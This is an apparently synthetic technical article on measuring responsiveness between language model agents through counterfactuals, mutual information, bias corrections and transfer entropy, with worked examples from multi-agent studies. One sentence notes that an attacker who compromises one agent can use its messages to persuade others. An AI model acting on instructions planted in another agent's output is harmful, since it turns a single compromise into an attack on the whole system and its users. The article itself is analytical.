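# Measuring whether language model agents respond to each other

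## What it means for one agent to respond to another

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a text, produces a message or an action, and then reads the result. Developers combine agents to write software or check each other's work, and researchers use groups of them to play economic games or simulate human societies. The records of these groups often look like conversation or cooperation. But the agents are conversing or cooperating only if at least one agent's output would have been different had the others written or done something else, and a record does not directly show this.

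### How one agent reaches another

A language model retains nothing between calls. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the bare model as a stateless generator of responses, and an agent as that model plus the machinery around it. At each step the agent receives an observation, fetches related material from a memory store, reasons, chooses an action, such as a web search or a move in a game, and carries it out with a tool. It then saves the observation, the action and the result so that it can use them in later steps. The model's next output depends only on its weights, the random draw that picks each word, and the text it receives at that step. This text is the agent's context, and another agent can affect the output only through it.

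Systems differ in what they put in an agent's context. In the simulation behind *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the context holds a fixed instruction about the environment, an identity profile, a buffer of recent conversation, and older exchanges retrieved by search from the agent's own database. Only the buffer and the retrieved exchanges can contain anything from another agent. In other systems, some agents can't receive anything from other agents. *MOC* (2026), a paper on how to connect agents, defines such an agent's response as a function of only its system prompt (its standing instructions) and the user's query.

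The simplest way for one agent's output to enter another's context is as a message. In the experiments of *Mind Viruses* (2026), messages appeared at the start of an agent's turn, in the part of the context that normally holds a human's request, under a line naming the sender. In one variant, the agent received only a notice that a message was waiting and had to call a tool to read it. If the agent never made that call, the message stayed in its inbox and never entered its context.

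An agent can respond to another agent's actions without any exchange of words. In a repeated game, its context may simply list what the other player chose last round, and Qi and colleagues cite agents that aligned their numerical choices in this way. Agents can also influence each other by changing something they share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives shared documents, code repositories and task queues as examples, and calls this stigmergy, a term biologists first used for the way termites build a nest. The usual example is the scent trail that one ant leaves and other ants follow. Stored memory can delay a response. A remark from round 3 may return to an agent's context in round 40, or never, depending on what the memory search retrieves.

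One agent can influence another even if nobody has set up a channel between them. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a small store for saving intermediate results. All four shared this store, but the prompt described it as a convenience for the agent's own work and did not mention other agents. Two of the agents each had half of an arithmetic problem, and neither could finish without a number the other had computed. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had a private store and the prompt was worded identically, the count was 0 of 50 in both experiments.

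### Responding and broadcasting

Responsiveness is how far an agent's output would change if another agent had said or done something else. This is a counterfactual: it compares what happened with what would have happened. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a single changed word proves little, and the comparison has to be between two distributions of possible outputs,

p(output | rest of the context, message m) and p(output | rest of the context, message m′),

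where m is the message that the other agent in fact sent and m′ is some replacement. If the two distributions coincide whatever the replacement, the agent is broadcasting. It produces output in a shared space, and the output does not depend on what the others there say or do.

Suppose two agents look after a chat for a community garden. The first writes that the tomatoes in bed four have blight and asks whether to pull them out today. The second answers that this is a wonderful example of what people can do when they care, and that it looks forward to learning more. The first replies that it could not agree more, and that small steps lead to big changes. If the opening message had instead reported that someone had stolen the water pump, both replies would fit just as well. An answer like "pull them before it rains, and keep them out of the compost" would no longer make sense.

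If a reply would still fit a different message, that is only a hint that the second agent did not respond to the first. The definition concerns what the second agent would have produced if it had received the other message, so the way to find out is to run it again with that message. It is just as easy to mistake a shared topic for a response. A reply about tomatoes may come from an agent whose standing instructions mention them and which would have brought them up anyway. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) found that agents on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all agents, mostly broadcast in parallel rather than responding to each other.

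*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which includes a scheme for classifying studies of agent societies, uses "broadcast" differently, for messages that every agent can access. An agent can broadcast in this sense and still respond to the others. The scheme's label for the absence of response is "no interaction", which covers cases where one agent's response does not affect another agent's output.

*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the effect of a variable on a model's output is not well defined until one fixes the text that replaces it, since models also react to mere wording. If an agent changes its move when "I will cooperate" becomes "I will defect", one should also check how often it changes its move when the same promise is reworded as "I am going to cooperate". Responsiveness can also be one-way, since an agent may respond to a partner that sends messages but does not respond itself.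 *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) describes interpersonal communication as requiring the stronger condition that the entities influence each other.

### Agreement without response

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) opens with the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals, but nearly always together. One would suspect a common source underground before supposing that either sets off the other. Groups of language model agents also have many common causes. A common cause here is anything two agents share that makes their outputs agree without either affecting the other.

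The most obvious shared cause of similar behavior is the model itself. Copies of a model have the same weights, and so the same leanings and blind spots. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had models judge situations in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Copies of one model failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some situations were hard for every model. After adjustment for difficulty, the excess disappeared for two smaller models, but copies of Claude Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected.

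Mixing models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning on human feedback are reasons for this. Those explanations seem plausible, but the correlations alone can't confirm them.

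A shared prompt can produce similar answers even from different models that never interact. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models separately for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. If the models had given those answers in a shared chat room, the repetition would look like imitation. Schaeffer and colleagues were re-examining a 2025 paper that had called such similarity an "Artificial Hivemind", and they found that its threshold for convergence was too easy to meet. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still passed the threshold because both answered the same prompt.

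Agents may also share news or feedback. If a price falls and a hundred trading agents sell, each may be reacting to the price rather than to the other agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes an agent that reacts to the state of its environment from one whose activity depends on how active the other agents are. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, and they can overlap. Once the selling moves the price that other agents read, the agents influence each other through the environment.

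Finally, two agents' choices can match even without a shared event. Two agents that cooperate in every round out of habit will match perfectly. If two agents each grow more cautious over time, their choices will shift together, and a chart of those choices will look as if the agents were adjusting to each other.

### Dependence and causal effect

Two outputs are statistically dependent if knowing one changes the odds of the other. To put a number on this one first needs a measure of how uncertain an output is, and the usual one is entropy, in bits:

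H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because one can mostly guess the result. A two-headed coin has 0. A choice between cooperating and defecting therefore never carries more than 1 bit, and an agent that cooperated in all of a hundred rounds shows none. Its record then contains no dependence on anything, although the agent might have defected the moment its partner did.

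Two agents' actions can easily be statistically dependent even if the agents never interact. Suppose two trading agents never see each other's orders but read the same news, which is bad on half of all days. Each sells with probability 0.9 on a bad day and 0.1 on a good day, and each makes its own random draw. Each agent therefore sells on half of all days, so if their choices were independent, both would sell on 25% of days. Instead, both sell on 41% of days (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1), and they make the same choice on 82% of days.

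Look at the bad days alone and the dependence is gone. Both agents sell on 81% of them, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9. The two choices are conditionally independent given the news: once one knows the news, learning what the first agent did says nothing further about the second. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this the mark of a common cause. In the formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a common cause C "screens off" A from B when

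P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

and the same holds when C is absent.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlated errors within "teams" whose members had no contact. Each team consisted of separate draws from one small model, which made rough numerical estimates. When errors were measured relative to the average error on each question, those of two teammates correlated at up to 0.65. But teammates shared a run, and some runs used a different version of the prompt. When errors were measured relative to the average for their question and run, the correlation was between −0.010 and +0.032, or about zero.

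Researchers can screen off only the common causes that someone has recorded. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families separately judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Shared errors like these made the panel's majority vote much less accurate than it would have been with independent votes. Item difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of this shortfall. The rest cannot come from the judges responding to each other, since none saw another's vote. Dependence that remains between interacting agents after allowing for the obvious common causes may therefore still come from a less obvious one.

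One agent can also affect another when the record shows no dependence between them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which one agent truthfully announces which of two actions it will take and the other picks the best reply. The rewards change at random every round, so the best reply to a given announcement is sometimes the first action and sometimes the second. The second agent uses the announcement every time, but over many rounds it takes both actions equally often after either announcement. A table of announcements against actions therefore shows no dependence. The dependence appears only when the analysis also includes the rewards.

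One thing has a causal effect on another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, changes the second. Testing this with people is expensive and often impossible. It is unusually easy for a single decision by a language model agent, because the agent's context is text that a researcher can edit before running the model again. It is much harder for a long history, where changing one message can alter everything after it.

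### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues worked with agents that learn by trial and reward, and their terms carry over to language models. *Positive signalling* means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what the sender has seen or will do. *Positive listening* means that a receiver's behaviour changes with the messages it receives. Formally, there must be some message m for which

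‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where π is the receiver's policy (its rule for choosing actions), o is its observation, 0 stands for a blank message, and the bars measure the distance between the courses of action that follow.

Signalling is thus a dependence and listening is an effect, and a system can have either without the other. An agent that announces "I will cooperate" whenever it is about to cooperate signals perfectly, even if its partner follows a fixed routine. Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in trained agents, whose messages still predicted the sender's actions when no receiver could see them. A receiver may also change its behaviour in response to a message that carries no information.

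The formal condition for listening is weak, as its inventors point out, and most agents that can communicate meet it to some degree. Language models meet it even more easily, because almost any change to the context slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word. It is more useful to measure how large the shift is and which output it affects. One run of the shared-store experiment shows why the output matters. An agent with a self-contained task had computed the eighth term of a sequence, 52, and saved it as "eighth_term". Another agent, working on a different sequence, then saved 77 under the same name. The first agent read the entry back, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect", and submitted 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues count this as access to another agent's entry, and rightly decline to infer listening from reads alone. The 77 affected the agent's reasoning, since the agent would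 not otherwise have remarked on it, but did not change its answer.

### Where independence is worth more

Responsiveness is not necessarily desirable. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) holds that if every voter does better than chance and all vote independently, a majority becomes more reliable as voters join. A panel of judges is useful because its members do not respond to each other. If the errors of Kohli's nine judges had been independent, their majority would have been about 94% accurate. It was 72.0% accurate, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and Kohli estimates that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The judges could not read each other's verdicts, so their errors were correlated through common causes. Letting them confer before voting would give each mistake another way to spread.

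Responding to each other also exposes agents to attack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that when agents read each other's output, each becomes a possible source of instructions for the others, and an attacker who compromises one gains a way to persuade the rest. However, the two agents with half a computation each could get the right answer only by using their partner's number.

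## Mutual information between agents' actions

Two trading agents that read the same news both sold on 41% of days, where independent choices would have given 25%. Mutual information turns such a gap into a single number: the bits by which knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. For two actions X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions, p(x, y) is the share of rounds with that combination, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares of rounds in which each agent took its own part of it. The product p(x) p(y) is how often the combination would occur if the agents chose independently. If every combination occurs exactly that often, each logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and so is the sum. Otherwise the sum is positive. One can also compute it from entropies, as H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where the last term is the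 entropy of the pair. Swapping X and Y changes nothing, so the number can't show which agent affected which.

### Two prompts and no contact

Suppose two agents each choose between cooperating and defecting and never see each other's choices. Under prompt P each cooperates 90% of the time, and under prompt Q 10% of the time. A researcher runs 100 rounds with each prompt. If the counts come out exactly as expected, the record looks like this:

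| Choices | Prompt P | Prompt Q | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Only the first cooperates | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Only the second cooperates | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Both defect | 1 | 81 | 82 |

In the pooled column, each agent cooperates in 100 of 200 rounds, so if their choices were independent, each row would contain a quarter of the rounds. The actual shares are 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41. Each of the two matching rows adds 0.41 × log₂(0.41 / 0.25) = 0.293 bits, and each of the other two adds 0.09 × log₂(0.09 / 0.25) = −0.133 bits. The total is 0.32 bits, about a third of the 1-bit maximum for two yes-or-no choices. Someone who saw only the pooled column could easily interpret this as coordination.

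Conditional mutual information is what remains once a third variable Z is known. One does the same calculation separately for each value of Z and averages the results:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) Σ p(x, y | z) log₂ [p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z))].

The agents' choices are independent under prompt P, as the trading agents' choices were on bad days. Both agents cooperate in 0.81 of the rounds, which is 0.9 × 0.9, and the other rows are also products of the agents' individual probabilities, so every fraction inside the logarithm is 1. The same holds for prompt Q. The conditional mutual information is therefore 0, and the prompt accounts for all of the 0.32 bits.

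Conditioning can also reveal a dependence that pooling hides. In a simple version of Lowe and colleagues' game with random rewards, an agent is rewarded for matching the announced action in half the rounds and for doing the opposite in the other half. If the agent always takes the rewarded action, the mutual information between announcement and action is 0 bits over all rounds but 1 bit after conditioning on the type of round.

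If Z is a result of the agents' choices, conditioning on it can make independent choices dependent. Suppose two agents each decide whether to cooperate by flipping their own fair coin, and Z is the number that cooperated. When Z is 1, which happens half the time, either agent's choice can be inferred from the other's. The conditional mutual information is therefore 0.5 bits, even though the agents chose independently. Scores and payoffs in a game log can cause the same problem because they also result from the agents' choices. It is safer to condition on variables that were fixed before either agent chose, such as the prompt, the model or the day's news.

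One also cannot condition on everything an agent read, because each added variable splits the rounds into smaller groups. If every context is unique, each group contains a single round, and the estimate is 0 whatever the agents do.

### Agents whose behavior never varies

The mutual information between two agents' actions can't exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so it is always 0 if one of them does the same thing in every round. It is therefore 0 for every pair of agents in a population that always cooperates.

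Agents can be responding to each other even when the mutual information between their actions is zero, as a case in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) shows. Two agents played 30 rounds without exchanging messages. Each responded to the other's last move, but they were out of step, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had concluded that the other "is unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and they defected in every round from then on. The mutual information between their actions over those last rounds is 0 bits, although each agent was defecting because of what the other had done. The evidence of response is in the earlier rounds, when their actions varied. Much of it is in how one agent's action related to the other's action in the next round, which only a lagged measure would detect.

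### From a message to the next action

The same formula works if one of the variables is a message. Applied to an agent's message and the agent's own next action, it measures positive signalling. Applied to one agent's message and another agent's next action, it is called instantaneous coordination:

IC = I(message of agent A at step t; action of agent B at step t + 1).

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used instantaneous coordination in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, along with a version that replaces agent A's message with its action. Their agents learned by trial and reward to gather apples in a simple grid world, and could send each other single symbols. Some agents received an extra reward for influencing others. On average, this reward equals a conditional mutual information. Instantaneous coordination was almost zero for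 agents without the reward and high for agents with it, but the high value appeared only in steps where influence was at or above its mean. Influence exceeded its mean in less than 10% of steps.

A measure that averages over all steps can easily miss occasional responses. Suppose agent B copies agent A's yes-or-no message in one step out of ten and flips a coin in the other nine. In the steps where B copies, the mutual information between A's message and B's action is 1 bit. Over all steps, the two match 55% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.007 bits.

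Instantaneous coordination also covers only two consecutive steps, so, as Jaques and colleagues point out, it can't capture a message that takes several symbols to convey and changes behavior only after the last one. This is a serious gap for language model agents, since an agent may act on a request many turns later. The measure also ignores context, so it gives 0 in the game with random rewards.

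Lowe and colleagues nevertheless treat a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening. This standard is too lenient when the two agents' actions share a cause. If the first agent in the two-prompt example announces its choice and the second never receives the announcement, instantaneous coordination is still 0.32 bits. Jaques and colleagues report the highest value among all pairs of agents, which creates a smaller problem. Ten agents form 90 sender-receiver pairs, and the highest of 90 noisy estimates is likely to be well above zero by chance.

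### What a short record does to the estimate

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known. In practice, we estimate them by counting and put the observed shares into the formula. The result, called the plug-in estimate, is too high when there are few rounds.

Suppose two unrelated agents play ten rounds and each cooperates in five. The estimated mutual information would be zero only if each of the four combinations of actions occurred in 2.5 rounds, which is impossible. The closest possible counts, such as 3, 2, 2 and 3, give an estimate of 0.03 bits. Since mutual information can't be negative, chance deviations from independence always push the estimate above zero.

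Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error. For k categories of one variable, m of the other and N samples, the plug-in estimate is too high by roughly

(k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Bâ uses natural logarithms, and the ln 2 converts the result to bits. For two binary actions over ten rounds, the formula gives 0.07 bits. For two variables with ten categories each over 100 rounds, it gives 0.58 bits, more than a strong common cause produces in the two-prompt example. The agent that copies one message in ten shares 0.007 bits with its partner, and two unrelated agents would show the same amount on average over 100 rounds.

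The simplest correction is to subtract the formula's value from the estimate. Bâ recommends this for up to about 200 samples and finds that it makes little difference beyond 500. But the formula is only an approximation for large N, and it fails badly when there are many categories and few samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied this type of correction to activity patterns in neural networks. When samples were plentiful relative to the number of distinct patterns, the correction removed 0.114 bits on average, less than the variation between repeated runs. When samples were scarce, it removed 3.7 bits on average, and some corrected values fell to about −3 bits. A negative value is an obvious warning, but according to the same paper, some more sophisticated corrections fail without one.

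Another approach is to build a null model by keeping the first agent's actions in order, shuffling the second agent's, and recomputing the mutual information many times. Suppose our two agents both cooperated in four of their ten rounds, both defected in four, and each cooperated alone in one. The plug-in estimate of mutual information is 0.28 bits. There are 252 ways to arrange the second agent's five cooperative rounds, and 52 of them (21%) give a value at least as high, so the result is no evidence of dependence. The usual large-sample test, which compares 2N times the mutual information (in natural units) with a chi-square distribution, would make the same result just significant at the 5% level. That test is unreliable with only ten rounds, so it is much better to count the shuffles.

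The average over all 252 arrangements is 0.086 bits, and subtracting it gives a corrected estimate of 0.19 bits. This correction subtracts too much if the real dependence is strong. If the second agent had copied the first in all ten rounds, the true value would be 1 bit, but the corrected estimate would be 0.91 bits. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, a paper on brain recordings, reports severe underestimates from this kind of subtraction.

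Neuroscientists have long faced this problem, because their experiments often have only a few dozen trials. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) tested another method, which needs no shuffling. It recomputes the estimate on half and on a quarter of the data, fits a curve to how the estimate falls as the sample grows, and extrapolates to unlimited data. In simulations of the information that two neurons carry about a stimulus, estimates corrected this way were mostly still too high, while those corrected by shuffling were mostly too low. The two estimates therefore give rough upper and lower bounds, and a weighted combination of them did better than either.

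All of these methods treat rounds as independent, but the rounds of a repeated game rarely are. If both agents drift from cooperation to defection, shuffling individual rounds removes the drift along with any response to each other. The original record then has higher mutual information than the shuffled ones, even if the agents never interacted. A researcher with many games can avoid this by keeping each agent's sequence intact and pairing it with a partner's sequence from a different game.

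### Sorting text into categories

Language model agents mostly produce sentences, and hardly any sentence occurs twice, so one has to sort messages into categories before counting them. As the number of categories grows, the bias soon exceeds any effect one could hope to find, but using only a few categories hides real responses. Suppose one agent names a number from 1 to 4 at random and another repeats it. The two messages share 2 bits of information. If they are sorted into odd and even, they share 1 bit, and if the only categories are "contains a number" and "contains no number", they share none. Merging categories can never raise the true mutual information, so a low value from coarse categories is weak evidence that the agents don't respond to each other.

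Sorting messages by topic can also create dependence. If a language model assigns the topics while reading the whole conversation, it may give an ambiguous reply the same topic as the message before it, and the labels then agree because of the labeller. Showing the model each message on its own prevents this.

### A test on numerical messages

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) used mutual information to test whether language model agents act on the messages they receive. Two agents running the same model played one of four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt or Harmony. In Harmony, cooperating is always the better choice. Each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish and did not reveal the other agent's description. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each pairing played 50 one-shot games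 and 20 games of ten rounds.

In the relevant conditions, the messages were sequences of ten numbers, either decimal or hexadecimal, with no agreed meaning. Some agents were told to send the other agent a message made of numbers. Others were told only to output random numbers, which the other agent then saw. In the control condition, the numbers came from an ordinary random number generator. When agents wrote the numbers, the first wrote its sequence, the second read it and wrote its own, and both saw the full exchange before acting.

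For the test, Buscemi and colleagues reduced each message to its most frequent number. They kept the five most common numbers as categories and put the rest into a sixth. They then computed the plug-in mutual information between this category and the receiver's choice to cooperate or not. A one-shot combination of model, game, pairing and number format has up to 100 pairs of message and action, so by Bâ's formula the estimate would be about 0.04 bits even if messages and actions were unrelated. Buscemi and colleagues did not correct for this bias, but they compared the estimate with 300 shuffles that assigned whole sequences of messages to different sequences of actions. The comparison is fair because the shuffled values have the same bias. They counted a combination as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, and as untestable if all actions were the same or there were fewer than 60 pairs.

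| Source of the numbers | Significant, one-shot | Significant, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 (35%) | 29 of 69 (42%) |
| Agents told to output random numbers | 23 of 57 (40%) | 12 of 63 (19%) |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 (5%) |

Chance alone would produce about 5% in each cell. Each cell had 96 combinations, so between a quarter and almost half dropped out. In one-shot play there were enough pairs, so the reason must nearly always have been constant actions. The test can't distinguish an agent that always defects because it ignores its partner from one that may have good reason to defect whatever the partner sends.

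The generated numbers might have given zero significant combinations only because truly random sequences rarely share a most frequent number. Nearly all of them land in the sixth category, which leaves too little variation to predict anything. To check this, Buscemi and colleagues repeated the one-shot test with the average of the ten numbers, divided into four equally large groups. This time, 3 of 53 combinations were significant with generated numbers, and 28 of 117 with numbers from agents.

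The design is meant to exclude common causes. Buscemi and colleagues test each pairing of personalities separately, because personality would shape both what agents send and what they do, and pooling cooperative pairs with selfish ones would recreate the two-prompt example. One-shot games remove history as another common cause. In a repeated game, a betrayal in round 3 may change both the partner's next message and the agent's own next move, making the two dependent even if nobody reads the messages, so they treat the ten-round results as only consistent with listening. They argue that a significant one-shot result can't come from a common cause, because the received message is the only thing in the receiver's context that differs between runs.

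That argument doesn't hold for pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent. The test pools both agents' decisions, so personality varies within the combination. In 18 of GPT-4o's 50 mixed Snowdrift games with decimal messages, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s and cooperated, while the selfish one sent ten 5s and defected. In those games, then, every agent that received 5s cooperated and every agent that received 3s defected. The received message and the action share a full bit of mutual information, and would even if both agents had acted on personality alone. Shuffling messages across the whole pool breaks this link too, so the combination would come out as significant. Numbers from a generator don't depend on who receives them, so the control would show no such link either way.

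Mixed pairs make up 32 of the 96 combinations in each condition, enough to account for all 21 or 23 significant one-shot results. The paper breaks down its counts by number format, not by pairing, so readers can't tell how many of these results come from mixed pairs. Shuffling only among agents in the same role would settle whether mixed pairs account for the results.

Even with roles separated, each agent sees its own message as well as the one it receives, and both can differ between runs. If the first agent's message affects both the second agent's reply and the first agent's own move, the reply and the move will be dependent even if the first agent ignored the reply. Conditioning on the agent's own message would help, but 50 runs is a small sample for that.

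Some agents clearly did respond to each other, in ways this test could hardly detect. In one Prisoner's Dilemma game, the cooperative agent sent the Fibonacci numbers from 1, 1, 2 up to 55. The selfish agent replied with the Fibonacci numbers from 2 up to 144, and then defected. In a Snowdrift game, the selfish agent answered the numbers from 1 to 10 with the numbers from 10 to 1, and also defected. Reducing each reply to its most frequent number, with ties going to whichever came first, leaves only "2" and "10".

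## Transfer entropy between agents over time

If agents respond to each other's last moves, one has to compare A's action in each round with B's in the next. But the mutual information between these is also positive if both agents merely follow similar routines. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), introduced transfer entropy to deal with this problem. It measures what A's past tells about B's next action beyond what B's own past tells:

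T(A→B) = Σ p(b′, b, a) log₂ [p(b′ | b, a) / p(b′ | b)],

where b′ is B's next action, b is B's last k actions, a is A's last l actions, and the sum runs over all combinations. This is the conditional mutual information between A's past and B's next action, given B's past. It also equals the entropy of B's next action given B's own past, minus its entropy once A's past is known too. Swapping the agents generally changes the value, so transfer entropy has a direction.

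The researcher chooses the history lengths k and l. Schreiber suggests setting l equal to k or to 1, and usually prefers 1 because it takes less computation. Long histories also require far more data. With two possible actions, there are 8 combinations to count if k = l = 1 and 128 if k = l = 3. If two unrelated agents choose at random for 100 rounds, small-sample bias alone produces an estimated transfer entropy of about 0.014 bits for k = l = 1 and roughly 0.4 bits for k = l = 3.

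### Copying and alternating

Suppose agent A flips a fair coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. Agent B repeats A's last move 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. B's last move doesn't help predict its next one, because the two depend on different coin flips, so B's next move has an entropy of 1 bit given only B's own past. Knowing A's last move reduces that entropy to 0.47 bits. The transfer entropy from A to B is the difference, 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero, because past moves don't help predict a fair coin flip. The mutual information between same-round moves is also zero, because B's move depends on A's previous flip and not on the current one.

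Suppose two agents both cooperate in odd rounds and both defect in even ones. Their moves always match and each move is equally common, so the same-round mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. But transfer entropy is zero in both directions, because each agent's last move already determines its next, leaving no uncertainty for the other agent's past to reduce.

The agents would produce this same log whether each played the opposite of its own last move or the opposite of its partner's. That zero seems right in the first case, but in the second each agent is fully responsive to the other. No statistic computed from the log can distinguish the two cases, because it would have the same value in both. Distinguishing them requires an agent to break its rule by mistake or an experimenter to change a move.

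Schreiber found the same result in a simulated row of 100 numbers, each updated at every step from its own value and its left-hand neighbor's. At one setting, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Mutual information between neighbors was 1 bit and transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber considers zero correct because the row was neither producing nor exchanging information. But the update rule still used the left-hand neighbor's value, so changing one number would have changed the one to its right.

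Perfect alternation is an extreme case, but *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) shows that correlation between two series can also lower the transfer entropy between them. The more closely B's past resembles A's, the less A's past can add to a prediction of B's future.

### Granger causality and directed information

Economists have long used a similar measure. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who proposed in 1956 that one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other. The economist Clive Granger turned this into a test. One predicts B's next value from B's past by linear regression, adds A's past, and compares the prediction errors:

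F(A→B) = ln(σ² / σ′²),

where σ² is the variance of the errors without A's past and σ′² the variance with it. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that for normally distributed data F is exactly twice the transfer entropy in natural units. If adding A's past halves the variance, F is ln 2, or 0.69, and the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. The regression is convenient for agents that name prices or bids, because it comes with a standard significance test. For choices between cooperating and defecting, counting combinations is more natural.

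The word "causality" is misleading here. Wiener's example was the 9 a.m. temperature in Boston and in Albany, which is west of Boston. Weather generally moves east, so Albany's temperature should help predict Boston's, but holding a lighter under the thermometer in Albany would not warm Boston. Barnett and colleagues say that one can identify physical causes unambiguously only by disturbing a system and observing what follows.

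Directed information, which the engineer James Massey defined in 1990, drops the limit on history length. It adds up, over all n rounds, what A's moves so far tell about B's current move beyond B's own earlier moves:

I(Aⁿ → Bⁿ) = Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ; Bᵢ | B₁ … Bᵢ₋₁).

*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Massey built on work by Hans Marko, who had applied a directional measure to the actions of two monkeys. It describes transfer entropy as an approximation with limited memory.

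Directed information also includes A's move in the current round, which transfer entropy leaves out. This matters if A speaks first in each round and B reads the message before acting, because B then responds within the same round. But the same-round part is symmetric between the agents, and it may instead come from an event that both agents saw in that round. Tsur and colleagues show that the mutual information between two complete records equals this same-round part plus the transfer entropies in both directions, computed with full histories. In the copying example, the records share 0.53 bits for every round after the first, all of it transfer entropy from A to B.

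### Hidden causes, delays and joint effects

Suppose the two trading agents read the same news, but A now trades on it the same day and B trades on it a day later. Each still follows the news 90% of the time, and each day's news is independent of the previous day's. B's trade then matches A's previous trade 82% of the time. The transfer entropy is 0.32 bits from A to B and zero from B to A. The trading record would be statistically the same if B copied A's previous trade 82% of the time.

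Conditioning on the news as well brings the value down to zero, and Schreiber suggests conditioning on any known common driver where the computation is feasible. Unrecorded drivers remain a problem. In Schreiber's example of a sleeping patient with apnea, transfer entropy was higher from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate, but Schreiber notes that both could have been responding to an external trigger.

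In a group, one agent can also influence another indirectly, through a third. If A persuades C and C persuades B, the transfer entropy from A to B can be positive even though B never reads anything A writes. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) found that in tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning suggests many direct links that do not exist.

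Poorly chosen history lengths can hide a real response or make one appear where there is none. If B copies the move A made two rounds ago, transfer entropy is zero with l = 1 and 0.53 bits with l = 2. A false response can appear when the history for B is too short. Suppose both agents repeat a fixed routine of two cooperations and two defections, with A one round behind B. B's last move does not determine its next one, but the last moves of both agents together do. Transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit in each direction with k = 1, although the agents ignore each other, and zero with k = 2. History lengths are especially hard to choose for language model agents, because a memory search may retrieve a remark from dozens of rounds earlier.

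Transfer entropy between pairs can also misrepresent effects that depend on several agents at once. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, give an example with two series. In terms of agents, A moves at random, and B repeats its last move if A cooperated and switches if A defected. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. James and colleagues object to crediting that bit to A, since neither A's last move nor B's own predicts B's next move without the other. They are right about the attribution, but B does respond to A, so a positive value is still correct if the aim is to measure responsiveness.

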